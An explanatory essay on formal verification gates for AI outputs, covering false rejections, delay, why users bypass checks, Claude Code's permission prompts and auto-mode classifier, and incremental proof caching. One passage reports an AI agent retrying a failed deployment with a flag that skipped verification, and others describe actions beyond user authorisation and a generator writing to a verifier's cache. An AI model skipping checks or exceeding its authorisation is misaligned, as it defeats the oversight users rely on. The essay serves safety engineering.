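# Reducing false rejections and delay in formal gates for AI outputs

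## What a formal gate does and where its costs come from

A formal gate is a mechanical check that an output must pass before it takes effect. The output may be code, a machine command or a plan for running a power grid. The gate checks it against a specification, a precise written statement of what the output must or must not do. Such gates predate the current wave of AI. Linux has one for eBPF, a framework that lets users load their own small programs into the kernel, the privileged core of the operating system. The eBPF verifier analyses every such program for memory safety, termination and type safety before the kernel accepts it, and programs that fail do not run (*Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier*, 2026).

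Some researchers want to put gates of this kind around AI systems. A proof covers every input within the specification's scope, not just the ones someone thought to test. But a gate also rejects some safe outputs and makes people wait, and both problems give users a reason to bypass it or press for looser rules.

### From output to verdict

Suppose a language model writes a function that works on an array of eight temperature readings, at positions 0 to 7. The specification has a single clause: the function must never read outside the array, whatever the input. In a language such as C, reading position 8 can crash the program or return the data stored next in memory, possibly a password.

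The generator, which here is the model but could be a person, proposes the function. The verifier derives proof obligations from the specification, which are the separate logical claims it must prove before it can accept the function. Each line that reads the array creates an obligation to prove that the position lies between 0 and 7 for every input that reaches that line.

If the function returns the reading at a position *i* that the caller supplies, the verifier can produce a counterexample, *i* = 8, and the gate correctly rejects the function. If the model adds a line that returns an error unless *i* lies between 0 and 7, the verifier can prove the obligation immediately and the gate accepts the function. Sometimes the verifier runs out of time with neither a proof nor a counterexample. A careful gate then rejects the function, because failing to find a counterexample doesn't prove that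 none exists.

For a physical system, the verifier also needs a model of the world. If the function controls a heater and the specification caps the room's temperature, the verifier can't check the cap from the code alone, and needs a model of how the room warms. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes the general arrangement. A "guaranteed safe" AI system has a world model, a safety specification and a verifier, which must approve every output before it reaches the world. The guarantee holds relative to the world model and need not be absolute. The paper ranks verifiers on a scale that runs from no guarantee (level 0), through standard tests and automated attacks, to a reliable upper bound on the probability of failure (level 9). Formal proof is the case where that bound is zero. Strong guarantees start at level 8, where an operator can at least calculate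 how much of the system's possible behaviour remains unexamined.

### Why a sound checker refuses some correct outputs

A gate is sound if, under its stated assumptions, it never accepts an output that violates its specification. Accepting such an output is a false acceptance, and refusing an output that meets the specification is a false rejection. Soundness does not prevent false rejections, since a gate that refused every output would still be sound. The Rutgers Architecture and Programming Languages Lab therefore lists three goals for the eBPF verifier: it should reject unsafe programs, avoid rejecting safe ones, and be quick both to load a program and to report a refusal.

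No automatic checker can fully meet all three for programs in general, as the array function shows. Suppose the function runs a program *P* that never touches the array, and then reads position 8. The function is unsafe exactly if *P* eventually finishes. A checker that always returned the right verdict could therefore be used to determine whether any given program finishes, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no procedure can do that. So a sound automatic checker must either reject some correct programs or fail to reach a verdict on them. Faster computers and better algorithms reduce the set of such programs, but some will always remain.

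Designers can avoid part of the problem by accepting only a restricted class of programs, as the eBPF verifier does. According to *SafeBPF* (2024), its first pass rejects programs with unbounded loops, and it also rejects programs above 4,096 instructions from unprivileged users or one million from privileged ones. These limits make the analysis more likely to finish, but the verifier also rejects harmless programs that fall outside them.

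A verifier with a sound design also needs correct code. *The eBPF Runtime in the Linux Kernel* (2024) points out that a logical bug, or a shortcut that skips a path wrongly classed as redundant, lets unsafe programs through, and that such errors are harder to keep out because the code is large and changes in every kernel release. Pressure for speed can therefore make a verifier less sound without anyone deciding to relax the standard.

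### Where false rejections come from

Many false rejections start with coarse approximation. Suppose the model writes a function that splits the eight readings into groups of *n* and *m* = 8 − *n*, then reads the last one at position *n* + *m* − 1. That position is always 7. But a fast verifier may store only the lowest and highest value of each variable. Its ranges for *n* and *m* are then both 0 to 8, which puts *n* + *m* − 1 anywhere from −1 to 15, so the gate rejects a safe function. Sun (2025), in *[PATCH RFC 00/17] bpf*, a proposal to the Linux kernel's developers, explained that eBPF's false rejections occur because intervals do not record how one value depends on another and the estimate loosens at every step.

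The same loss of detail can send the verifier down paths that no real execution takes. *Detecting Empty Abstractions and Pruning Dead Paths in the Linux eBPF Verifier* describes a value with a lower bound of 15 and an upper bound of 10. No number satisfies both bounds, so the path is dead and the verifier could drop it. Instead, the verifier kept analyzing the path, and when it detected the contradiction, it reset the bounds to allow any number. A harmless read later on that path can then fail the check.

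Limits on time and size also cause refusals. *Safe and usable kernel extensions with Rex* (2025) examined 72 code changes that developers of well-known eBPF projects had made to get past the verifier, and found that the original program was safe in every case. The most common change, in 27 of the 72, was to split up or simplify a program that exceeded the verifier's internal limits. The developers of BMC, a cache that runs inside the kernel, had to divide their code into seven linked programs. Because the sample includes only workarounds and leaves out every program that passed at the first attempt, it can't be used to estimate how often the verifier errs. It does show that competent teams with correct code have had to do extra work to pass the verifier.

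Verifiers also reject some correct code because the proof needs a hint that the author hasn't given. Suppose the function adds up the readings in a loop that starts at position 0 and stops when the position equals 8. A person can see that the position stays in range, but many verifiers cannot prove it unless the author writes it down as a loop invariant, a statement that holds on every pass. A compiler can also remove the evidence after the author has supplied it. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* (2026) shows a correct program of a few lines that the verifier rejects because the compiler, with its optimisations off, emits instructions in which the verifier classes a pointer as an ordinary number.

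A specification may itself be too strict. The eBPF rules forbid unreachable instructions, which do no damage because they never run, and *SafeBPF* notes that some of these structural rules clash with compiler optimisations, so that correctly compiled programs fail. These are correct rejections, since the programs do break the written rules, but the rules are at fault. People who write specifications for AI have a reason to make them too strict, because "harm" is very hard to define. Dalrymple and colleagues discuss "conservative" conditions that are sufficient for safety but not necessary, for example that an AI system have no incentive to influence any part of the outside world. A great deal of useful and harmless behaviour would fail that condition.

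World models can be pessimistic in the same way. Dalrymple and colleagues ask that the model cover every relevant effect and, where feasible, include too much rather than too little. They suggest modelling human behaviour as a set of possible behaviours and requiring the verifier to establish safety for each. In the running example, suppose the model allows the sensor to deliver six to eight readings, but the real device always delivers eight. The verifier then rejects a function that reads position 7, even though that position always exists on the real device.

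Doubt about the model also compounds over time. If the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a proof about *n* steps supports a real-world confidence of (1 − ε)ⁿ. If ε is 0.001, that is about 99% over ten steps and 37% over a thousand. A gate that required 99% would refuse the thousand-step plan even if the proof were flawless. Partly for this reason, Dalrymple and colleagues suggest approving a system for a limited period and verifying it again before renewal, which avoids some refusals but requires more frequent checks.

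### Where the time goes

The most obvious delay is the search for a proof. A verifier that follows every path through a function has about a million to check after twenty independent two-way branches, unless it can merge or skip some. Where automatic search fails, people have had to write the proof. *Safeguarded AI* (2026), a call for proposals from Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), puts the verification of seL4, a small operating-system kernel, at about 27 person-years for 9,300 lines of code. AI has begun to reduce this work. In a 2025 benchmark by Bursuc and colleagues, cited in the same document, off-the-shelf language models wrote verified programs from specifications alone for 82% of tasks in the verification language Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean. Newer models have probably moved those figures, but the spread suggests that the wait depends a lot on the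 choice of verifier.

Other delays have little to do with the difficulty of the proof. If a gate re-checks a whole codebase after each edit, a one-line change takes as long to check as the first submission. If two hundred AI agents submit work at once to a checker that handles one job at a time, at thirty seconds each, the last agent waits an hour and forty minutes. In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 thesis of the ARIA programme behind that call, Ammann asks for incremental and parallel checking for these reasons. Human review is harder to speed up. Ammann argues that as machines take over the proofs, trust comes to depend on the specifications and assumptions, which people still have to read carefully.

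False rejections add to the delay because each one makes more work for the author, often without much guidance. *Characterizing and Bridging the Diagnostic Gap in eBPF Verifier Rejections* explains that the eBPF verifier's final error message identifies the instruction where the check stopped, but the program lost the necessary proof at an earlier instruction. The developer has to search a long log by hand to find that instruction.

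### Lower friction or a weaker gate

A gate can reject fewer outputs simply by accepting ones it should reject. A change lowers friction if every output it newly accepts still meets the old specification, and otherwise it weakens the gate. To state this test formally, let *S* be the set of outputs that meet the old specification, *A* the set the old gate accepted and *A′* the set the new gate accepts. Everything in *A′* but not in *A* must belong to *S*. A change that only makes the gate faster passes because it accepts nothing new.

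If an analysis that records *n* + *m* = 8 replaces the interval analysis, the gate also accepts the safe function that reads position 7. A longer time limit is safe too, because every function the gate newly accepts has a completed proof. Accepting every function whose check times out is unsafe. Most of them may be fine, but some compute for a very long time and then read position 8. Sun's proposal is safe if its checker is sound, because a program outside the kernel does most of the reasoning and returns a proof, which the kernel checks before relying on the tighter bounds.

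The test counts dropping the ban on unreachable instructions as weakening, although the rule was too strict to begin with and dropping it leaves no one worse off. This classification is right even if the change is good, because whoever drops the rule is changing the standard and has to defend the new one on its merits. Improving the verifier cannot justify the new standard. World models raise a similar problem. Narrowing "six to eight readings" to "exactly eight" is harmless if the device always delivers eight, but only measurements of the device can establish that.

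An operator also cannot apply the test by sampling. Finding no violations in a thousand newly accepted functions is encouraging, but keeping the guarantee after a change requires an argument that the changed gate is still sound.

### From a universal gatekeeper to verification tools

The most ambitious plan for formal gates came from the ARIA programme. Its original thesis, *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), proposed a "gatekeeper" between a powerful AI system and its surroundings. Frontier models would help experts write the world model and the specification, search for proofs, and train a controller that is easy to verify. A simple proof checker would make the final decision, and a more cautious backup policy would take over if verification failed. ARIA's *Developing a 'Safeguarded AI' programme with guaranteed safety standards* (2024) announced £59 million in funding over four years,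 with electricity grids and clinical trials among the intended uses.

Beyond a working prototype, Dalrymple hoped researchers would come to agree that the approach could make advanced AI safe in under fifteen years, while delivering more than 5% of unconstrained AI's potential value along the way. Rival developers would then have reason to commit to it together. He wrote that a safe system is of no use unless people will accept it in place of less safe ones. Dalrymple and colleagues similarly argued that people are tempted to disregard expensive safety measures, but that once good specifications and scalable verifiers exist, each new system should cost much less to check.

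In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that the agency had abandoned its search for a dedicated machine-learning team because frontier models were improving so fast that many of the abilities the team was meant to develop would soon arrive anyway. ARIA then dropped the planned next phase of work on physical systems and turned to cybersecurity. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* programme page adds that rapid progress had disproved the hypothesis that high-risk AI might not become openly available.

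Ammann, who succeeded Dalrymple as programme director, says the pace of AI progress led the programme to move £18 million from fine-tuning models to verification tools. Ammann also attributes the programme's current focus on making society more resilient to the lower likelihood of timely international consensus on a gatekeeper workflow. ARIA has since put £22 million into eight projects that test whether AI can help produce proofs for production-grade software and hardware, with targets ranging from the containment of AI agents to code on Android phones.

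Neither reason counts against the logic of the gate, and proof checking remains central to the programme. But an agreement requiring developers to use a gate is now less likely. Without such an agreement, each operator must decide whether a gate is worth the refusals and delay.

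## When bypassing a gate becomes the cheaper choice

An operator who installs a gate depends on people to use it. A developer with a deadline can submit an output and wait for the verdict, or look for a way around the gate. Researchers have studied this choice mostly in office security, where employers have long asked staff to follow rules that slow their work.

### Why people stop complying

*The Compliance Budget* (Beautement, Sasse and Wonham, 2008) reports interviews with 17 employees of two large companies about why they did or did not follow security policies. Their decisions depended heavily on what they personally expected to gain or lose by complying. The paper describes a person's willingness to comply as a budget. According to *Game-Theoretic Modeling and Analysis of Insider Compliance with Security Policy* (Moore, Ickes and colleagues, 2023), people will put only a limited amount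 of perceived effort into security, and they tend to ignore a rule whose burden seems much greater than its benefit. The effort adds up over time, and once people have used up the budget they become less likely to follow any rule that takes effort, especially if they used it up quickly. So a gate with many false rejections could make a developer less willing to follow an unrelated rule, such as encrypting a laptop.

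The burden users perceive can be much greater than the time a check takes. Sasse, in *Designing for the Human Element in Security*, counts delay, failure and the effort of restarting an interrupted task as burdens, and adds that what users perceive matters more than what an observer can measure. A ten-second check that breaks someone's concentration may delay their work by several minutes.

Seventeen interviews can't show how much each factor matters, but a 2019 meta-analysis by Cram, reproduced by Moore and colleagues, gives a rough idea. Across 25 studies, the burden of complying had a correlation of −0.57 with compliance. The severity of punishment had a correlation of 0.32, and rewards only 0.09. The correlation for burden varied widely by region, at −0.13 in Asia-Pacific studies and −0.90 in European ones, and none of these figures proves causation. But they suggest that an employer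 who wants more compliance should try reducing the effort it takes before raising the penalty. Interviews with 126 employees in *Comply or die is dead* also pointed to a perceived conflict between security and productive work.

Herley (2009), in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities*, went further and argued that users who reject security advice are usually being rational. If a piece of advice lowers the yearly chance of falling victim to an attack by Δp, and a victim loses *H*, following it is worthwhile only if the effort it takes each year is worth less than Δp·*H*. For example, if an attack hits 1% of users each year and each victim spends ten hours clearing up, even advice that prevented every attack would have to take less than a second a day. Herley calculated that a user who spent a minute a day checking web addresses for signs of phishing would use 365 minutes a year to avoid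 an expected loss of 2.2 minutes.

He thought security experts missed this because they talk about the worst case, while users experience the average one. His starkest example was browser warnings about faulty website certificates. As far as he could tell, practically all of them were false alarms, and he knew of no evidence that one had ever saved a user from harm.

Herley's conclusion doesn't apply to every gate. In his examples, the effort of prevention exceeded the total harm, so society lost nothing when users ignored the advice. A gate on shared code or a power grid mostly protects other people, so a user may have good reason to bypass it even when its benefit to everyone else easily justifies the effort. A milder version of this problem appears in Herley's material on online fraud. Banks covered nearly all the losses, so their customers had little reason to take care.

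Rasmussen (1997), in *Risk management in a dynamic society*, described how such choices add up over time. Workers have some freedom in how they do a job, and by varying it slightly they discover which methods take less effort. Managers press for lower costs. Both pressures push normal practice towards the limit of what is safe, and practice can cross that limit without anyone deciding to. Backup protections make the drift harder to notice, because skipping one of several defences has no immediate visible effect. Rasmussen's example was the ferry that capsized at Zeebrugge, where staff in separate parts of the shipping company had each tried to save money or time and none of them could see how their decisions combined.

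He doubted that wider safety margins would solve this, since people adapt to the extra room, and he expected safety campaigns to work only while someone kept up the pressure. He preferred to make the boundary visible, arguing that working close to a known boundary may be safer than requiring an excessive margin that erodes unpredictably. This is a good argument for precise gates, because users can learn where the danger lies if a gate refuses only what is unsafe, but they learn to discount its refusals if most are false.

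### A simple cost model

These accounts suggest a rough model of the choice a user faces with each output:

cost of complying = *w* + *q·r* + *u·L*

cost of bypassing = *b* + *d*

Here *w* is the waiting time, *q* is the share of submissions the gate falsely rejects, and *r* is the rework each false rejection causes. *u* is the share the gate correctly rejects, and *L* is the value the user loses from each correct rejection, for example because a feature can't ship. *b* is the effort of bypassing the gate, and *d* is the penalty and harm the user expects to bear personally for doing so. The user won't count harm to others unless the user cares about it or someone holds the user accountable for it.

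In an illustrative example, a gate takes 10 minutes per submission. It falsely rejects 5% of submissions, each requiring an hour of rework, and correctly rejects 2%, each losing the user four hours. Complying therefore takes an average of 10 + 3 + 4.8 = 17.8 minutes per submission. Bypassing the gate takes 2 minutes and carries a 1% chance of consequences equivalent to losing an eight-hour working day, for an average of 2 + 4.8 = 6.8 minutes. A user who considers only these losses bypasses the gate.

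Suppose engineers then cut the wait to one minute, false rejections to 2% and the rework to ten minutes. The expected loss from complying is now 6.0 minutes, so the user goes through the gate. But if the refused outputs become twice as valuable, the loss rises to 10.8 minutes and bypassing is again the better choice.

| Illustrative case | *w* | *q·r* | *u·L* | Complying | Bypassing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
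| Slow, imprecise gate | 10 | 3.0 | 4.8 | 17.8 | 6.8 |
| Fast, precise gate | 1 | 0.2 | 4.8 | 6.0 | 6.8 |
| Same gate, refused outputs worth twice as much | 1 | 0.2 | 9.6 | 10.8 | 6.8 |

Making the gate faster and more precise does not change *u·L*. This user would bypass even an instant gate with no false rejections once a refused output was worth more than 340 minutes, because 2% of 340 is 6.8. To reduce bypassing further, an operator has to reduce the number of violations, give the user something useful in place of the refused output, or make bypassing harder or less attractive.

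The averages also understate the problem, because users often know which of their outputs will fail. For an output known to be in violation, *u* is 1, and the user loses 241 minutes by complying with the improved gate, compared with 6.8 by bypassing it. The incentive to bypass is therefore strongest for the outputs that the gate is meant to stop. An operator who sees that only 1% of outputs bypass the gate can't assume that they are representative of all outputs.

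People can also often bypass a gate for many outputs at once. If one setting turns off the check for the next hundred outputs, the two minutes of effort shrink to about one second per output. The total for bypassing is then about 4.8 minutes per output, compared with 6.0 for the improved gate, so the improvements don't change the user's decision.

Penalties can make compliance the better choice again, although their effect depends on whether the user expects to be caught. *Circumventing Circumvention*, a microeconomic analysis of employees who evade security controls, concluded that education and enforcement often work better together unless evasion is already rampant. Both would change *d* in the model above, because education changes the harm a user expects and enforcement changes the expected penalty.

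The model treats each submission separately, whereas the compliance budget implies that the fiftieth check of the day feels more burdensome than the first. It also assumes that people weigh complying against bypassing, when many act from habit. The model is useful mainly for working out which term a proposed improvement changes.

### Claude Code's permission prompts

Claude Code, a coding agent from the AI company Anthropic, provides unusually detailed data on how people behave when checks interrupt them. It lets the AI model Claude edit files and run commands on the user's computer. In its original default mode, it asks the user to approve these actions first. The prompts cause the same kind of delay as a formal gate, and users can switch them off. They are not a formal gate themselves, because a person makes the decision and there is no written specification.

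Claude Code users approve nearly every command prompt. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports an approval rate of 93%, and Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports 97%. A high rate doesn't prove that users are careless, since most commands are safe. Anthropic points out that the same users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents for approval, so they can say no. The comparison is suggestive at best, because users may reject a plan over taste, while command prompts mostly concern safety.

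Many users avoid the permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that skips permission checks. By June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a standing rule that lets some shell commands run without a prompt. Anthropic reports that 5% allowed any shell command and another 43% had rules for interpreters such as Python, which allow nearly as much because a Python program can do almost anything a shell command can. The share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks.

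Starting a session with the checks off bypasses the gate, while a broad allow-rule weakens it, because the prompts remain but cover much less. Such rules also fit Rasmussen's account of drift, since a user writes one to avoid a tedious prompt, nothing bad happens, and the rule stays. In the cost model, *b* is close to zero because one setting removes hundreds of prompts, and *d* looks small because accidents are rare. Even a few seconds of waiting can then make bypassing more attractive than complying.

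AI agents can also bypass checks themselves, and the prospect of a reprimand may not deter them as it might an employee. In one case from Anthropic's internal log of agent misbehaviour, a deployment command failed a preliminary check and Claude retried it with a flag that skipped verification. Anthropic attributes the cases in this log to overeagerness, meaning that the agent was trying to do the user's task but took a step the user hadn't authorised.

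### How auto mode lowers the cost of complying

Anthropic's response was auto mode, which replaces most of the prompts with an automatic check. Auto mode sorts actions into three tiers. In the first, Claude can use tools that cannot modify anything, such as file search, without a check, and the user's narrow allow-rules still apply. In the second, Claude can edit files inside the project without a check, because the user can review those edits through version control. Everything else, including shell commands and web requests, goes to a classifier, a language model that judges whether an action is dangerous and whether the user authorised it. Auto mode sets aside allow-rules broad enough to run arbitrary code, because they would let the riskiest commands skip the classifier.

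The classifier first gives a quick yes-or-no answer and is instructed to block if in doubt. If that answer is to block, it reviews the same material and reasons through the case before deciding. It sees the user's messages and Claude's commands but not Claude's explanations, so Claude can't use them to argue for approval.

When the classifier blocks an action, Claude receives the reason and an instruction to find a safer way without trying to get around the block. After three refusals in a row, or twenty in a session, the user has to step in. A false rejection therefore usually makes the agent try once more instead of interrupting the user.

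In the model, the tiers reduce *w*, the second stage reduces *q*, and returning the refusal to Claude reduces *r*. If Claude finds a safe way to reach the same goal, *L* falls as well. *Running auto mode in production* (Vorwerck, 2026), a collection of customer accounts that Anthropic published, reports that Claude works nine times longer between interruptions than under the previous default. At Gusto, a software company, about 10% of session transcripts included a refusal. Anthropic presents this as a sign that the classifier is useful, but the count doesn't separate correct rejections from false ones.

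Some users still choose closer review when they can see the danger. One Gusto engineer, for whom *d* is large, told Vorwerck that he switches out of auto mode and checks each action by hand when a session touches production infrastructure, because he remains responsible for what happens.

Anthropic has added a category of actions, such as sending secrets to an outside service, that the classifier should never approve. A user who wants to take one of these actions has to run the command by hand or leave auto mode, which takes a keyboard shortcut. If the user values the action enough, *u·L* is large while *b* is only a keystroke, and a better classifier won't change that.

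Anthropic made auto mode the default on several plans in August 2026. According to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), by 12 November it was the default for interactive sessions on every plan, except in configurations covered by HIPAA, the American health-privacy law. The model predicts that fewer people will turn off all checks now that complying is easier. The 25% figure predates the change of default, so it can't be used to test that prediction.

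### Is auto mode safer than asking people?

Anthropic commissioned a study with 1,053 paid professional testers, who worked on coding tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the study replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused it in 143 cases (13.6%). Auto mode blocked 937 of the same commands (89%), including 800 that the testers approved, and allowed 6 that the testers refused.

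The testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5% after fifty or more prompts, as the compliance budget would predict. But each tester faced only one dangerous command, so the two rates come from different people rather than from the same people as they tired.

Anthropic was evaluating its own product and published the results to support a change it wanted to make. The testers may have been less careful than usual because they weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose, though knowing they were being evaluated might have made them more careful. The gap is wide enough that auto mode probably beats habitual clicking. The study doesn't establish that auto mode beats an attentive reviewer with a personal stake, and Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

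Evidence from real use is harder to interpret. Anthropic had a model grade the harm in sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those in auto mode. But if other users, like the Gusto engineer, choose manual review for their most dangerous work, serious harm was already more likely in the manual sessions.

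Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, also tested auto mode by inserting synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, its miss rate fell from 12% to 7%, though it missed about 2% of the attacks it had caught before. Anthropic also hired Trajectory Labs to test hidden malicious instructions, and none of its 720 attempts succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode. That result is little evidence of how well the classifier works, because the average success rate against the latest Claude models was only 0.09% even without permission checks.

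### Trading one error for another

Anthropic reports that on 10,000 real commands from its employees, the first stage alone falsely rejected 8.5% of harmless actions, or about one in 12. Adding the second stage cut this to 0.4%, or one in 250.

Anthropic also tested 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond what the user authorised. The first stage wrongly accepted 6.6% of them, and the full system accepted 17%. On 1,000 synthetic attempts to leak data, false acceptances rose from 1.8% to 5.7%. The 17% is very uncertain, because nine misses out of 52 would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from about 9% to 30%. The direction of the change is not in doubt, however, because the second stage reviews only actions that the first has blocked, and every dangerous action it releases adds a false acceptance.

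The full system is therefore a weaker gate than the first stage alone, though much better than no checks. Anthropic makes a similar distinction, saying the 17% rate is arguably a step backwards for someone who had been carefully reviewing every action.

A sound gate can avoid this trade-off by using two stages. A fast interval analysis could check every program, and a slower analysis that tracks relations between variables could re-examine those the first rejects. If both are sound, the second stage can accept correct programs that the first rejected, but it can't let a violation through. The second stage does add delay. If the fast check takes one second and 8.5% of programs need another minute, the average wait is about six seconds, but the wait for those programs is 61 seconds. A statistical classifier can also reduce both kinds of error at once, through better training or more information,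 but its operator has no proof that a particular release is safe.

This advantage requires a specification precise enough to prove things about. Claude Code's hardest cases don't have one, because they depend on what the user meant. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier recognised the danger but misjudged the user's consent. For instance, when a user asked Claude to "clean up" a proposed code change, the classifier took this as permission to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history.

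Many written rules are also hard to formalise. *When "Do Not" Is Not Deny* (2026) examined the security rules people write in instruction files for Claude Code. An automated estimate suggested that Claude Code's built-in controls could cover 16.6% of them, but labels from human reviewers supported a much lower share. A rule such as "never commit secrets" depends on the content of a file, which the permission patterns don't inspect. A richer specification language could capture some of these rules, but someone would still have to define what counts as a secret.

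An operator could avoid the question of consent by banning every force-push. A formal gate could enforce that rule without false acceptances, but it would also refuse the force-pushes that users had explicitly requested. Those refusals would be correct rejections under the new rule, so the burden would move from *q·r* to *u·L*, which a faster or more precise verifier can't reduce.

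## Re-checking only what changed

A developer or an AI agent usually edits a small part of a large codebase. If the gate can establish that the edit doesn't affect the rest, it needs to check only the edit, which shortens the waiting time *w* without changing the standard. Ammann asks for this kind of incremental checking. The savings can be very large, but they depend on how the program divides into parts and whether old proofs still work.

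### Contracts between procedures

Verifiers such as Dafny check one procedure at a time. Each procedure has a contract made up of a precondition, which must be true when the procedure is called, and a postcondition, which will be true when it returns. To check a procedure, the verifier assumes the precondition and proves that the body establishes the postcondition. Where the body calls another procedure, the verifier proves that procedure's precondition, assumes its postcondition and ignores its body.

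Suppose three procedures handle the eight temperature readings. A sends a daily report and calls B to get the highest temperature. B calls C to find the position of the highest reading, then reads the array at that position. C's postcondition is that the position lies between 0 and 7, which is enough for the verifier to prove that B never reads outside the array.

If the model rewrites C's body with a faster search, the verifier checks only the new body against C's contract. B's proof still holds because it never used C's old body. If the model instead changes C's contract so that C can also return −1, meaning the sensor delivered no valid reading, the verifier must check both B and C. B fails because it could read position −1. Once the model adds a test for −1, B passes. A needs no new check as long as B's contract stays the same.

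A generator can rewrite internal contracts like C's without weakening the gate, because the verifier re-checks every caller. But if the generator could loosen the contracts at the program's outer edge, it would be setting its own standard, because those contracts are the specification.

Suppose a codebase has 1,000 procedures that each take two seconds to check. The table adds this wait to the time the user loses with the fast, precise gate in the earlier cost model. In that model, the user loses 5.0 minutes per submission to false and correct rejections combined, or 6.8 minutes by bypassing the gate.

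| Illustrative case | Procedures checked | Wait | Cost of complying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full check after every edit | 1,000 | 2,000 seconds | 38.3 minutes |
| Changed body | 1 | 2 seconds | 5.0 minutes |
| Changed contract with 300 callers | 301 | 602 seconds | 15.0 minutes |

For most edits, checking only what changed is enough to make compliance the cheaper choice.

### How Dafny reuses old results

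*The Dafny Integrated Development Environment* (Leino and Wüstholz, 2014) describes an editor that runs the Dafny verifier in the background while the user types. The editor caches each result. The verifier computes a checksum, a short code derived from the content, for each procedure's body and another for its contract. It computes both from the program's parsed structure, so editing a comment doesn't change them.

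The verifier then combines the body's checksum with those of everything the proof relies on: the procedure's own contract, the contracts of the procedures it calls, and any definitions these contracts use. If the cache holds a result with the same combined checksum, the verifier reports that result. Otherwise it checks the procedure again and stores the new result.

A change can spread further through definitions than through contracts. A Dafny contract can refer to a named condition, such as "valid position", whose definition the verifier uses in its proofs. If someone edits that definition, the verifier has to re-check every procedure that depends on it, whether directly or through other definitions and calls.

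A verifier that caches one result per procedure has to re-check a long procedure in full after an edit to a single branch. *Fine-Grained Caching of Verification Results* (Leino and Wüstholz, 2015) avoids this by extending the cache to individual checks. The verifier computes a checksum for each statement from its text and all the statements on the paths leading to it. If the checksum for a check still matches, the verifier assumes the check holds if it passed last time, and immediately reports the old error if it failed.

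Contract changes need more care, because the earlier proof of a check after a call may have relied on the old postcondition. Let *Q* be the old postcondition and *P* a later condition that the verifier proved last time. After the call, the verifier records in a variable *a* whether *Q* holds for the returned value. It then assumes *a* ⇒ *P* (if *a* is true, *P* holds), so it has to prove *P* only when *a* is false.

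In the example, *Q* is 0 ≤ *r* ≤ 7, where *r* is the position C returns. If the model strengthens C's contract by adding that no other reading is higher than the one at *r*, *Q* still always holds, and the verifier can skip the old checks in B. If the model instead allows C to return −1, *a* is false when *r* = −1. The verifier then checks B's array read for that case and finds the error.

To measure the gains, Leino and Wüstholz recorded eight sessions of expert users working on Dafny programs of several hundred lines, with up to 255 versions per session. Caching whole procedures cut the verifier's running time by more than a factor of ten in many sessions. Caching individual checks made the verifier another 17% faster on average and 42% faster in the best case. One session gained almost nothing from the finer cache, apparently because a single check that the verifier couldn't skip took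 most of the time.

Caching also reduced timeouts. After one edit to a definition, the finer cache halved the running time from 28 to 14 seconds and let the verifier finish a procedure that had exceeded its ten-second limit. Since a conservative gate rejects inconclusive results such as timeouts, caching removes some false rejections as well as delay.

These sessions suit caching unusually well because the editor submitted new versions while people were still typing and successive versions differed very little. An AI agent that rewrites forty procedures before submitting them would benefit less.

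### When an old result is safe to reuse

Reusing results keeps a gate sound only if the cache tracks everything each proof relied on. Suppose C's contract gives the highest valid position as *N* − 1, and a settings file defines *N* as 8. The operator installs a sensor with six readings and changes *N* to 6, but C's body still searches eight positions. If the checksum leaves out the settings file, the gate reuses the old result for C and accepts a procedure that can return position 7, even though the verifier works correctly. For a physical system, the world model is also a dependency, so a new estimate of how quickly a room warms invalidates every proof that used the old one.

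A cached result also depends on the verifier's version and settings. Leino and Wüstholz designed the Dafny cache for quick feedback and didn't try to make it robust to changes in Dafny itself. That is reasonable in an editor, but a gate that keeps results for months has to record the verifier version and settings that produced them.

Dafny and many similar tools pass their proof obligations to an SMT solver, a program that decides whether a set of logical and arithmetic conditions can all be true at once. The verifier uses the solver to check whether an obligation could fail, and the obligation holds if the solver proves that it can't. *Sundance* (Shah, Jones and colleagues, 2026) notes that researchers have found bugs in these solvers. If an update fixes a bug that let the solver accept false claims, a gate that keeps its old results also keeps any false acceptances the bug caused.

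*Learning to Formulate* (2026) uses AI agents to optimise the hardware and software that run AI models. When a program changes, the system rebuilds its proof obligations and reuses an earlier solver result only if the logical formula, checker, specification and solver context all match. It never treats an unresolved result as a proof. In a controlled sequence of 16 revisions that included three deliberate faults, reusing certificates for unchanged parts gave the same verdicts as full checking in all 192 comparisons. This is encouraging, but three faults are too few to rule out rare errors in dependency tracking.

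An operator also has to prevent the generator from writing to the cache. Otherwise, the generator could store an acceptance for code the verifier never checked.

### Checking each change in industry

Facebook and Amazon Web Services have made this kind of checking part of ordinary software development, according to *Boost the Impact of Continuous Formal Verification in Industry* (Monteiro, Gadelha and Cordeiro, 2019). Facebook used Infer, a program analyser, to check its code continuously as developers changed it. Infer is compositional, meaning that it analyses parts of a program separately and combines the results. Amazon Web Services proved the correctness of s2n, its implementation of the TLS encryption protocol. It used its continuous-integration tools, which automatically build and test new code, to keep proving s2n correct as the software changed.

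Monteiro and colleagues also proposed a way to keep a change to one function from forcing re-verification of the code that depends on it. Before re-verifying an edited function, their method tests whether the new version is equivalent to the old one. It first compares the two versions' parsed structures, which can be enough to show that a developer only renamed something. If the structures differ, it tries to prove equivalence within a time limit. If the proof succeeds, the old results remain valid for the function and for any unchanged code that depends on it.

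If time runs out, the method treats the versions as different, which is safe for a gate because the worst outcome is an unnecessary check. The rest of the proposal suits a gate less well. It verifies changed functions by generalising existing tests, and Monteiro and colleagues acknowledge that they still had to balance coverage against soundness. They were still building the tools when they published.

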